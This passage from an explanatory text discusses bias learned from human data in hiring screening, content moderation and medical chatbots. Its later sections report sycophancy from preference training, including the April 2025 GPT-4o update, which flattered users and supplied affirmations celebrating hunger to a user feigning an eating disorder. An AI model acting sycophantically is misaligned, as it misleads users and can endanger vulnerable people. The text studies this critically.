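Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a program that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, which could still recommend equal shares of men and women overall.

A program can also pass the ratio test while rejecting one group much more often than another. If it accepts 90% of one group and 75% of another, the ratio is 0.83, although it rejects people in the second group two and a half times as often. The 6% disadvantage that Wang and colleagues found for disabled candidates corresponds to a ratio of about 0.94. An employer with that ratio would pass, even if the same model disadvantaged disabled people at thousands of employers.

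Repeated rejection is another harm that the ratio doesn't measure. Of the applicants who applied to ten positions through pymetrics, 4% were recommended for none, more than Bommasani and colleagues would expect if the decisions were independent. Applicants from any group could be rejected repeatedly if their results differed from those of current employees at several companies.

Nor does the ratio measure whether the right people were selected. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants in one group are qualified and 30 of 100 in another. A perfect program would select exactly those people and fail with a ratio of 0.5. A lottery that gave everyone a 45% chance would pass with an expected ratio of 1. An alternative measure, the equal opportunity difference, compares only qualified applicants:

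equal opportunity difference = share of qualified applicants selected in one group − the same share in the other

The perfect program gets the ideal score of zero on this measure. But an employer can calculate it only if it knows which rejected applicants were qualified, and it usually doesn't because of the selective labels problem. Even the simpler ratio needs data that many employers lack. More than 60% of the applicants in the pymetrics data had not reported belonging to any of the four racial groups in the study.

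### The case against disparate impact

Critics argue that the doctrine pushes employers to select by race in order to avoid a lawsuit. They have a good example in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters promotion exams. On the captain's exam, 64% of White candidates passed, compared with 37.5% of Black and Hispanic candidates, a ratio of 0.59. The city feared a disparate impact suit and threw out the results. Firefighters who had done well sued, and the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in their favor, holding that the city could not discard the results because of race without strong evidence that it would have lost the suit it feared.

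Critics also point out that unequal selection rates can come from unequal schooling or experience, which an employer did not cause. The 0.8 threshold is a convention, and nothing important changes between ratios of 0.79 and 0.81.

These are good reasons not to treat the ratio as conclusive, and the law doesn't. A low ratio starts an inquiry, and an employer with evidence that its test predicts performance can keep the test. The objection is stronger in practice, because an employer may find it cheaper to adjust the numbers than to gather that evidence. The evidence is also weakest for people who scored badly, since the employer seldom hired them. Occasionally interviewing or hiring applicants whom the program would reject would help with both problems by showing whether its rejections are justified.

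### Lawsuits and regulation since 2025

The most important American test of these rules for AI is *Mobley v. Workday*, a proposed class action filed in 2023. The plaintiffs argue that Workday's screening software, which many employers use, discriminated against them. On June 22, 2026, Judge Rita Lin largely refused to dismiss recent additions to the case, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). The claims she allowed include one that the software penalizes signs of disability or illness, such as gaps in employment history. Workday denies the claims and says its technology considers only job qualifications. Even if it does, a disparate impact claim could still succeed, because neutral-looking qualifications can exclude one group more than another, as Duke Power's diploma requirement did.

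The court has not decided whether the software discriminated, and the current dispute is about who can sue together. More than 15,000 people have joined the claim on behalf of older applicants. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up that group and reject the wider class action, as Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports. The company argues that its customers made the decisions and that each customer chooses which features to use and how to configure them. If the effects vary widely between employers, an average across all of them would reveal little, as with pymetrics. The hearing on the older applicants' group is set for March 9, 2027, according to Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026).

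In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. The order cannot repeal an act of Congress, so private plaintiffs can still sue, but they can expect less help from the government. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the order's effect on employment law remained unclear. Some states have gone the other way. Mills reports that since October 1, 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from defending against discrimination claims by saying that an AI program made the decision.

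The European Union's AI Act classifies hiring systems as high-risk. It requires their training data to be sufficiently representative, and it requires developers to examine the data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination. The records at St George's might have met the first requirement, since they came from the school's own applicants, but an honest examination would have found such biases. These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amendment that took effect in July postponed them to December 2, 2027, according to the *National Law Review* article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

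## Content moderation trained on past labels and removals

Social media companies seldom learn whether a post they removed would have hurt anyone, whereas employers eventually learn how their hires turned out. Moderators also rarely get the hindsight that let physicians reassess old intensive-care decisions. Moderation programs are therefore trained mainly on people's judgments of posts at the time. Moderators make mistakes in these judgments, removing some harmless posts and leaving up a great deal of abuse.

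### From past decisions to a moderation model

Developers often start with posts that paid annotators have labeled, for example as offensive or not. A program learns to predict the label from the text and gives each new post a score. The platform chooses a threshold and removes or reviews posts that score above it. Other programs learn from moderators' past removals. Platforms also keep digital fingerprints of images that reviewers have rejected, and software removes any copy it finds.

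A program trained on past removals learns to remove whatever moderators removed, for good reasons or bad. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019) uses more than 2.8 million removed comments from 100 Reddit communities to train one classifier for each community. The kinds of comments that at least 85 of the classifiers would remove included racist and homophobic slurs, but also criticism of moderators and political views about Donald Trump that the community opposed.

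The same kind of record makes abuse look acceptable. According to *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022), Reddit moderators removed only one in twenty comments that broke widely shared norms in 2016, and one in ten in 2020. Suppose 600 of 10,000 comments are abusive and moderators remove one in ten of those. The record contains 60 abusive comments marked as removed and 540 marked as kept. If a program trained on this record can't tell which abusive comments moderators will catch, its best estimate for each is a 10% chance of removal. With a removal threshold of 50%, it removes none. Leaving abuse up would still pass a coverage check, because the data contain nine examples of it for every removal.

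Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including OpenAI's, Amazon's and Google's. The services often treated words such as "black" as signs of hate. They flagged too many posts that argued against hate speech or used a slur in a friendly way, and they missed too many that demeaned a group without using a slur. Training data can also be much narrower than their size suggests. Hartmann and colleagues note that in one well-known dataset, a single author wrote 90% of the racist tweets.

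### Tweets in African American English

African American English is a variety of English with its own consistent grammar, used by many, but not all, Black Americans. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues examined how annotators and classifiers treated this variety. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its words and trained classifiers on two widely used datasets. The table shows results for the first dataset, about 25,000 tweets that its creators found by searching for terms from a hate speech list.

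| | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Tweets not labeled offensive that the classifier called offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Offensive or hateful tweets that the classifier called neither | 1.1% | 7.9% |

The classifier was more accurate on African American English, yet it wrongly called tweets in that dialect offensive five times as often. Both can be true because annotators had labeled nearly all of those tweets offensive. The classifier wrongly flagged 46.3% of the tweets without that label, and its total error rate was 5.7%, so tweets without the label can make up at most about 12% of the group (0.057 ÷ 0.463). A program that called every tweet in the group offensive would therefore have been right at least 87% of the time. This problem doesn't show up in overall accuracy, but it does in a comparison between groups, like the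 ones employment law requires.

The 46.3% may also understate the harm, because it covers only tweets that the annotators had not labeled offensive. If they wrongly labeled a friendly greeting offensive and the classifier repeated the mistake, the table counts that as a correct answer.

The second dataset gave a similar result. The classifier wrongly labeled 26.0% of tweets in African American English as abusive, compared with 4.5% in White-aligned English. When Sap and colleagues applied the classifiers to 56 million other tweets, those in African American English were more than twice as likely to be labeled offensive or abusive. This comparison relies on the assumption that tweets in the two dialects are equally toxic on average.

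An out-of-distribution defense would not flag any of these tweets as unfamiliar. The first dataset has many tweets in African American English, most with the same label, so a new one falls in a region where the classifier has plenty of data to support a confident prediction.

Sap and colleagues then tested whether the labels would change if annotators knew more. They collected five labels for each of 1,351 tweets under three conditions, with different annotators in each. One group saw only the tweet. Another also saw its likely dialect, and a third was prompted to think about the author's likely race. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English.

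| | Tweet only | With dialect | With likely race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could offend someone | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Offends me | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

All the differences from the first column are statistically significant except the one for dialect in the second row. The tweets were the same in each condition, so the original labels partly reflected what the annotators didn't know about the author. The experiment can't establish which labels are right. About 75% of the annotators were White, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

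### Language models as moderators

Language models show a similar gap, even though they learn from far more varied text than those classifiers did. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 20 pairs of short messages expressing frustration or confrontation. Both messages in a pair had the same content, but one was in African American English and the other in Standard American English. Eighteen of the 19 models labeled the African American English versions toxic more often, and the average gap across all the models was 9.1 percentage points.

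Twenty pairs is a small sample, and Törnberg made them by applying a list of grammatical features, so they may not resemble what people write. But they hold the meaning constant, which Sap and colleagues could not do with real tweets.

Törnberg also found that all 19 models rated people with distinctively Black names as slightly more hireable than people with White names, but rated writers of African American English as less hireable, by 30.5 points on average. Törnberg suggests that developers may have corrected the bias that auditors can most easily see. A hiring audit that changed only names would miss the bias against African American English.

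Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested a harder task, recognizing when people use a slur in a friendly or proud way within the group it once targeted. They used 300 posts containing one of three slurs, each labeled by at least five members of the relevant community. They compared the majority label with the output of eight language-model systems and Perspective, an older scoring tool from Google's sister company Jigsaw. Their measure was Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

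κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Across all the posts, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30. They did worst on the slur that Black communities have reclaimed, where almost every score was below zero. A program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right on about 59% of the posts. Only two systems were more accurate than that, both with extra definitions in their instructions.

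The models date from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and others), so newer ones may do better. The community members answered assuming that the author belonged to the group, while the models' basic instructions only defined the task. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from missing information, as it did among the annotators in 2019.

Companies increasingly write their moderation policies in plain language and have a model apply them, which makes the policies easy to change. Chance and Chang tried this with ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model, by adding a statement that reclaimed language does not violate the policy. The model's estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. It flagged fewer reclaimed uses mainly because it became more lenient with every post, which increases the risk of missing real abuse.

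Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, argue that both kinds of error occur because systems judge a message by its words instead of by what the sender is doing with them. The systems therefore flag a slur between friends and miss an adult politely asking a child to keep their chats secret. Two of the three researchers work for a vendor, Tuteliq, but their tests used public data and open systems. In 51 of 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than individual native speakers at telling hateful messages from harmless ones that looked similar.

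Sabadin and colleagues also describe an older test in which four systems correctly classified almost all harmless swearing but only 18% to 40% of harmless reclaimed slurs. They suggest that the systems had seen plenty of harmless swearing in training but few friendly uses of slurs. If so, the shortage of friendly examples is part of the problem, and adding more would help, provided that the people labeling them understood the posts.

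### Asking about a fact and asking about a rule

Even annotators who understand a post can label it differently depending on the question they are asked. For *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) wrote four simple rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a building's rules on dogs and a forum's guidelines for comments. Each prohibited three features, including, respectively, high skin exposure, high sugar content, an aggressive-looking dog and obscene language. The researchers collected 2,000 images or comments for each rule and recruited two groups online to label them, with 20 people from each group labeling every item.

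The factual group never saw the rule and only marked which of the three features were present. The researchers counted an item as a violation if a person marked any of them. The judgment group read the rule, decided whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their decision. Since each rule depended only on those features, the two methods should have given the same result.

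The factual group marked more violations than the other group under all four rules. Zewe's *Study*, an MIT News article, gives an average gap of 8% for clothing and 20% for dogs. Balagopalan and colleagues put the clothing gap at about 10% when they ignore the direction of each difference, and below 8% when they let opposite differences cancel out. The gap was largest where people disagreed most. The two groups' labels differed significantly for 63% of the meals that divided the factual group.

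Differences in context don't fully explain the gap between the groups' labels. The judgment group had more context, and skin exposure that seems high at the office may not seem high on a night out. But the researchers also told a third group what setting each item was for, such as an office or school, while still asking only about features. This group's labels also differed significantly from the judgment group's.

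Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people worry more about wrongly accusing someone than about wrongly describing a picture. Suppose a labeler thinks there is a probability p that a comment is obscene, and considers a false accusation w times as bad as a missed violation. Calling it a violation has an expected cost of w(1 − p), and letting it pass has an expected cost of p. The labeler should call it a violation only when:

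p > w ÷ (1 + w)

For a purely factual question, both errors are equally bad, so w = 1 and the threshold is 0.5. If a false accusation is three times as bad as a missed violation, the threshold is 0.75. If p is 0.6, the same person could then reasonably say that a comment is obscene but does not break the rule against obscenity. The first answer is a good label for a search engine that finds obscene text, but the wrong one for a program that punishes people. The researchers did not test this explanation directly.

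Balagopalan and colleagues trained some models on the factual labels and others on the judgments, then tested all of them against people's judgments. The models trained on factual labels were less accurate and wrongly found more violations under all four rules. Accuracy fell about as much as it did from randomly corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. For forum comments, using judgments as labels raised accuracy by 5.5% and switching to a larger model raised it by 2.1%, though results on that dataset were noisy.

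This experiment separates coverage from labeling unusually well, because the two kinds of model differed only in the question the labelers were asked. Both trained on the same images and comments, so any measure of how close a new item was to those examples would have been identical.

Asking about the rule is an improvement only if the rule and the people applying it are sound. The labelers were online workers applying invented rules, and Balagopalan and colleagues expect judgments to vary between groups and cultures. Leniency is also not always right. For a credible threat of violence, a missed violation may be worse than a false accusation, so w should be below 1 and the threshold below 0.5.

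### One mistaken entry in an image bank

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing in Colombia, a Facebook user posted a cartoon that resembled the crest of the national police. It showed three officers beating a person on the ground. Sixteen months later, Facebook's owner, Meta, removed the post automatically because the cartoon matched an image in a bank of material linked to criminal organizations. *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a decision by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation, explains that a human reviewer had added the image by mistake. Meta's procedure for this type of bank requires two reviewers to agree, but this didn't prevent the error.

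The software then removed identical copies across the platform. Users appealed 215 of the removals, and 210 of the appeals (98%) succeeded. But Meta rejected this user's appeal, saying the cartoon broke a different rule, against inciting violence. It later admitted that both decisions were wrong.

The successful appeals restored individual posts but left the cartoon in the bank. They also triggered an alert to Meta's engineers, but a month later nobody had acted on it. Meta removed the cartoon from the bank and reversed the remaining removals only after the Board took up the case.

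Meta didn't let the Board publish the total number of removals, but suppose it was 2,000. After the 210 successful appeals, 1,790 records would still have marked the cartoon as a violation. If Meta had trained a classifier on all 2,000 records, about 90% of the examples would have supported the original mistake. The simple penalty used for the invented hospital would have fallen from 1 for a single record to about 0.02, so the error would have seemed well supported even though all 1,790 records came from one mistaken entry. Counting records is a sensible way to measure evidence only if the records are reasonably independent, and automatic removals are copies of an earlier decision.

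The appeals were better evidence because people looked at the post again. Even a few would have justified a review. Suppose the cartoon broke the rules and reviewers wrongly granted one appeal in five, with each error independent of the others. The chance that at least nine of the first ten appeals would succeed is then about 4 in a million.

The Board recommended that frequent successful appeals trigger a review of the banked image, that Meta limit how long this takes, and that it publish error rates for its banks. Meta said in its response, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, that it expected more of its teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker". This pauses enforcement against an image until someone reviews it, once a small number of appeals have succeeded and they make up a reasonable share of the total. Meta declined to publish the error rates, arguing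 that figures for a single part of its system could mislead.

Appeals are a limited way to correct mistakes. Many people don't appeal, and those who do may have stronger cases, so the 98% success rate doesn't measure how often the banks are wrong. Reviewers can also repeat the mistake, as they did with this user. And appeals against removals can't correct decisions that wrongly leave abuse up.

### Meta's estimate of its own mistakes

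In January 2025, Meta said that one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes. According to eMarketer's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*, Meta announced that it would stop using automated systems to look for every kind of violation and focus them on serious ones, such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud. It would generally wait for a user to report a post before acting on less serious violations. It also relaxed some of its rules on hateful speech.

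Meta's figures improved afterward. Weekly enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by more than 75%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). Social Media Today reported that the company put its third-quarter precision, the share of removals that were correct, at more than 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram. By the end of June 2026, the figures were about 91% and 92%, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

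Precision can rise simply because a platform removes less. In the invented example below, 1,000 posts break the rules.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 1,000 | 500 |
| Correct removals | 850 | 455 |
| Mistaken removals | 150 | 45 |
| Precision | 85% | 91% |
| Violations left up | 150 | 545 |

Mistaken removals fall by 70%, while the number of violations left up more than triples. Meta took down 3.4 million posts for hateful conduct in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.4 million a year earlier. But Meta estimates that the share of viewed content that breaks its rules stayed about the same for most types of content.

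But both measures depend on the rules. SMEX, a digital rights group, points out that the January changes affected how Meta assesses hate speech, so the new figures may not reflect what is happening on its platforms. If a company stops prohibiting an insult, leaving it up no longer counts as a failure. The measures also depend on the people who apply the rules. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram to better training for the reviewers who label the samples.

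Meta's *Precision* says the company estimates precision by having people check samples of removed posts against its policies. This is a better test than asking whether a removal resembles earlier ones, because the reviewers apply a written standard. But an overall average can hide a high error rate for one group. If 10% of removals involved posts in one dialect, and 45% of those were mistakes, overall precision would still be 91% as long as only 5% of the other removals were mistakes.

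### When annotators disagree

People must still interpret a written policy, and they often disagree. In the 2019 experiment, pairs of annotators agreed 74% of the time on whether a tweet offended them, but the reported kappa of 0.30 implies that chance alone would have produced about 63% agreement.

Some of the disagreement between annotators is systematic. Sabadin and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Sap and others in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic. A moderation model trained on such annotators' labels would reproduce both errors, leaving up more abuse of Black users and removing more of their own posts.

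Researchers often settle disagreements among annotators by majority vote, which works well if most of them understand the post. Suppose three-quarters of the available annotators misread a friendly greeting as an insult. A majority of five annotators chosen at random will be wrong about 90% of the time, and a majority of 25 will be wrong more than 99% of the time. As with the hospital's records, more labels from the same source make the wrong answer look more certain.

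Choosing different annotators can help, but who should decide depends on the question. People who use a slur in a friendly way are better placed than outsiders to judge whether a particular use was friendly, because that is partly a question of meaning. But the people the word might hurt and the company that enforces the rule also have a stake in whether a platform should allow it. Members of a community can also judge badly when their own interests are involved, as Reddit moderators may have done when they removed criticism of themselves. Balagopalan and colleagues recommend using representative groups of labelers and collecting their judgments under conditions designed to limit bias, although they acknowledge that this costs much more than reusing old decisions.

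Another option is to preserve the disagreement. The dataset that Chance and Chang used keeps every annotator's answer, so a platform could act automatically on unanimous labels and send a three-to-two split to a human reviewer. This can fail if none of the annotators know the dialect, because all five may agree on the wrong reading, and the post will then never reach a reviewer.

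## Chatbots trained on human text and user approval

Developers first train a chatbot's language model to predict the next word in a large collection of books, articles and web pages. They then adjust it using feedback on its answers, such as a paid rater's choice between two answers or a user's click on a thumbs-up button. The text contains what people have written, whether or not it was true, and the ratings reflect what people liked when they read it. If discredited medical advice is common in the text, or if people rate flattery highly, the data may support such answers even when the developer rejects them.

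### A kidney formula that outlasted its justification

Doctors usually estimate how well a patient's kidneys filter blood from the level of creatinine, a waste product that comes mainly from muscle. From 1999, widely used formulas also adjusted for whether the patient was Black. According to *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, the justification was that Black people have more muscle on average. The 2009 version multiplied a Black patient's result by 1.159.

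The multiplier made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than other patients' with the same blood test result. In the United States, adults can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant once the estimate falls to 20. If the formula gives a White patient 18, a Black patient of the same age and sex with the same creatinine gets 20.9 and can't start until the disease gets worse. Mensah (2026), in *Race-Free Equations and Cardiovascular Risk Assessment*, notes that a 2021 consensus statement recommended formulas without race because race is a social category, not a biological variable. By then, medical writing had included the race-based versions for more than twenty years.

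A model that simply matches its training text will give the old formula about as often as the text does. If 80% of the passages about kidney formulas predate the change, about four in five of the model's answers will use the old formula. A coverage check would not flag these answers, because the text contains so many examples of the old formula.

*Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (Omiye, Lester and colleagues, 2023) tested whether chatbots still gave race-based medical answers. Four physicians wrote nine questions about race-based formulas and false beliefs, and the researchers asked ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude each question five times. All four chatbots gave some race-based answers. ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes included race in the kidney formula even when the question did not mention it, and some of their answers repeated the claim about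 muscle. The chatbots gave race-based answers about lung capacity only when the question mentioned a Black patient. All four also described nonexistent differences in skin thickness between Black and White people.

The same chatbots gave much better answers about whether race has a genetic basis and whether White people have larger brains. Omiye and colleagues suggest that human feedback may have corrected the answers on subjects where misinformation is well known, although the companies keep their training methods secret. If so, the raters caught the falsehoods they recognized but missed a formula that looked like ordinary medicine. OpenAI and Google said at the time that they were working to reduce bias, according to Chief Healthcare Executive's *AI chatbot answers on health questions indicate racial bias*.

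### Later tests of race in medical answers

In *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how much race still affected three models' estimates of kidney function. They invented 20,000 patients who varied in age, sex, creatinine and race, asked the models for an estimate for each patient, and calculated the multiplier for Black patients that best fit the answers.

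| Source of the estimate | Multiplier for Black patients |
|---|---|
| 2009 formula, with race | 1.159 |
| GPT-4 | 1.153 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.227 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.008 |
| 2021 formula, without race | 1 |

GPT-4's multiplier was so close to the 2009 formula's that the model had probably learned the formula itself. Claude's was larger than the formula's. Gemini's was almost zero, so a model can learn from human text without keeping the old multiplier. All three models came out by 2024, and newer versions may give different results.

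More recent models seem to recognize race-based reasoning when asked to look for it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MedHELM RaceBasedMed* is a 167-item benchmark in which models judge whether a medical answer relies on harmful race-based reasoning. The lab tested 13 models on it and lists it as saturated, meaning scores are too high for it to distinguish the best models.

Language models recognize changes in medical advice more often than they fully incorporate them. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, gave 14 models an old recommendation along with evidence from the updated guideline, then asked for current advice. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognized 98.0% of 1,709 revisions from across medicine but fully incorporated only 77.9%, and much of the gap came from missing details. Even with the new evidence,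 5.9% of answers from the small model studied most closely kept outdated content. Telling the model to put the new evidence first lowered that to 4.3%.

Results are better in tests of treatment decisions. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave 17 models the same cases of patients in pain, changing only the patient's race and sex. They ran some models with several settings. After correcting for the number of tests, they found no significant difference in any of their 1,386 comparisons. The models' ratings of pain were nearly identical across groups. Their decisions about opioids were harder to measure, and a smaller companion study of four models could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points. An earlier test had found differences in treatment between groups in GPT-2 and GPT-3, which were not trained to follow instructions.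 Young and Matthews take that earlier result as evidence that a model can learn the disparity from text, not that current models show it.

Models can still exaggerate a real pattern. For *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), Docking, Li and colleagues had o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 write 36,000 descriptions of typical American patients across 18 conditions. Compared with published statistics, the share of Black patients for the median condition was 44 percentage points too high in o3-mini's cases and 31 points too high in DeepSeek-R1's. An earlier study found a 15-point excess for GPT-4. In a sample of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the text described a disease as "more prevalent in" a group, and the model then chose a patient from that group without using actual rates. If the largest group makes up 40% of patients, always choosing a patient from that group raises its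 share to 100%.

New versions can also lose good behavior. In *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, Chang, Farah and colleagues (2025) had 80 clinicians, students and technical experts try to provoke bad answers. GPT-4o gave inappropriate answers to 20.4% of their 376 prompts, compared with 25.8% for GPT-3.5. But for 81 of the prompts, GPT-3.5 answered appropriately and a newer version did not. Bias was a problem in 29 of GPT-4o's 77 inappropriate answers. The prompts were deliberately difficult, so these rates are weak evidence about everyday use.

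### How a small preference for agreement grows

Ratings can correct some of what a model learns from text, but they have biases of their own. Developers often train a preference model, a separate program that learns from raters' choices and gives each answer a score. In the standard version, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores, r_A and r_B:

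P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Suppose one answer agrees with a user's mistake, another corrects it, and raters choose the agreeable answer 60% of the time. The preference model then scores the agreeable one higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With the KL penalty described earlier and β = 0.1, training on that score raises the agreeable answer's probability from 10% to about 86%.

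*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, found this kind of bias in real ratings. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. In about 15,000 comparisons, agreement with the user's stated views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. The researchers also wrote answers to people who held one of 266 common misconceptions. The preference model for Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time, though part of that margin may reflect better writing. For the hardest misconceptions, the sycophantic answer still scored higher than a well-explained correction 45% of the time. Human raters usually chose the well-explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to refute.

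The models already showed some sycophancy before they were optimized against a preference model, so ratings are not its only source. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proves that ratings make sycophancy more common when they reward it. The paper also derives the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing sycophancy, though this penalty would not remove any that the base model already had.

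### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people and, by OpenAI's account, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test reported by Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT supplied them, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger".

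OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, says the company had given too much weight to short-term feedback. Three days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account of the training and the decision to release.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

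Changes that pass separately can fail together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the main signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, while each of two new signals scores the flattering answer two points higher. If one new signal gets 20% of the weight, the honest answer still leads by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points. If both get 20%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points, since 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and has not published an experiment that separates the real causes.

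The update then went through OpenAI's usual review. The automated tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off but did not identify sycophancy as the problem. The safety tests that could block a release focused on malicious users seeking help to cause harm, but this model was encouraging ordinary users. No release test measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI employees had been discussing the risk for some time.

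OpenAI had to weigh the testers' unease against the favorable numbers, and it released the update. By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The favorable trial was weak evidence because it had the same flaw as the training signal. The update rewarded answers that users liked, and the trial then measured whether users liked the answers. Checking how closely the answers resembled ordinary human text would probably have missed the problem too, since people often write praise and encouragement. The testers' impressions were vaguer, but the testers were comparing the model's behavior with what OpenAI wanted.

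OpenAI's written rules, the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy. But a rule affects a release only if someone checks the model against it and has the authority to stop the release. Afterward, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behavior problems block a launch even when user trials looked good.

### When users prefer the worse advice

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested whether users notice flattery and mark it down. They found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, including when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone.

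They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Those who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers as higher quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trained on those ratings, or on how often people came back, would reward the harmful advice. The experiments measured people's intentions soon after the conversation, so they don't show how long the effect lasts.

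Training a model against sycophancy seems to reduce it. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy in conversations typical of real use and trained the model to lower that score. On OpenAI's test, the score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. OpenAI chose both the target and the test, so the result shows that a model can learn to meet a standard that someone measures, but it is weaker evidence about flattery that the test misses.

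### What written rules add

A written rule against flattery still applies when flattery is common or popular. OpenAI's Model Spec says its models exist to help users, not to flatter them or agree with them all the time. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which the company rewrote in January 2026, also says they should not be sycophantic. It says users' reliance on Claude is acceptable only if they would endorse that reliance on reflection. This is a higher standard than a thumbs-up, which may record a reaction of a few seconds.

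Testers can also use a rule to design a test of whether a chatbot follows it. Under the Model Spec, the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. Testers can ask the same factual question twice, changing only the opinion the user expresses, much as Collier changed only an applicant's sex and race at St George's. They also need to know how often the answer changes when the identical question is repeated. Young and Matthews cite a study in which a clinical AI agent changed its action in 8.7% of identical reruns. If a similar model changed its answer in 12% of the opinion tests, the user's opinion might account for only about 3 of those 12 percentage points.

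Critics object that such rules are vague. People can reject praise for starvation without a precise definition of sycophancy, but a beginner who shares a weak first novel may need both encouragement and criticism, and reasonable people would disagree about the balance. Developers can reduce the vagueness with worked examples, and both companies' documents explain the reasons behind their rules. But developers cannot remove it entirely, because a rule precise enough to apply mechanically would be wrong in some cases its writers did not foresee.

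Another objection is that the companies choosing the rules profit when people enjoy their products and keep using them. OpenAI said after the rollback that it was exploring ways to bring "broader, democratic feedback" into ChatGPT's default behavior. Publishing the rules helps in the meantime because outsiders can point out where a model breaks them, which they could not do with unpublished reward weights. But publication doesn't give users a vote, and a company can rewrite a rule that its model keeps breaking.

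Rules can also preserve old mistakes. Until 2021, a chatbot told to follow standard medical guidelines would have used the race-based kidney formula. The specialists who set the standard had endorsed it, much as cardiologists once endorsed encainide.

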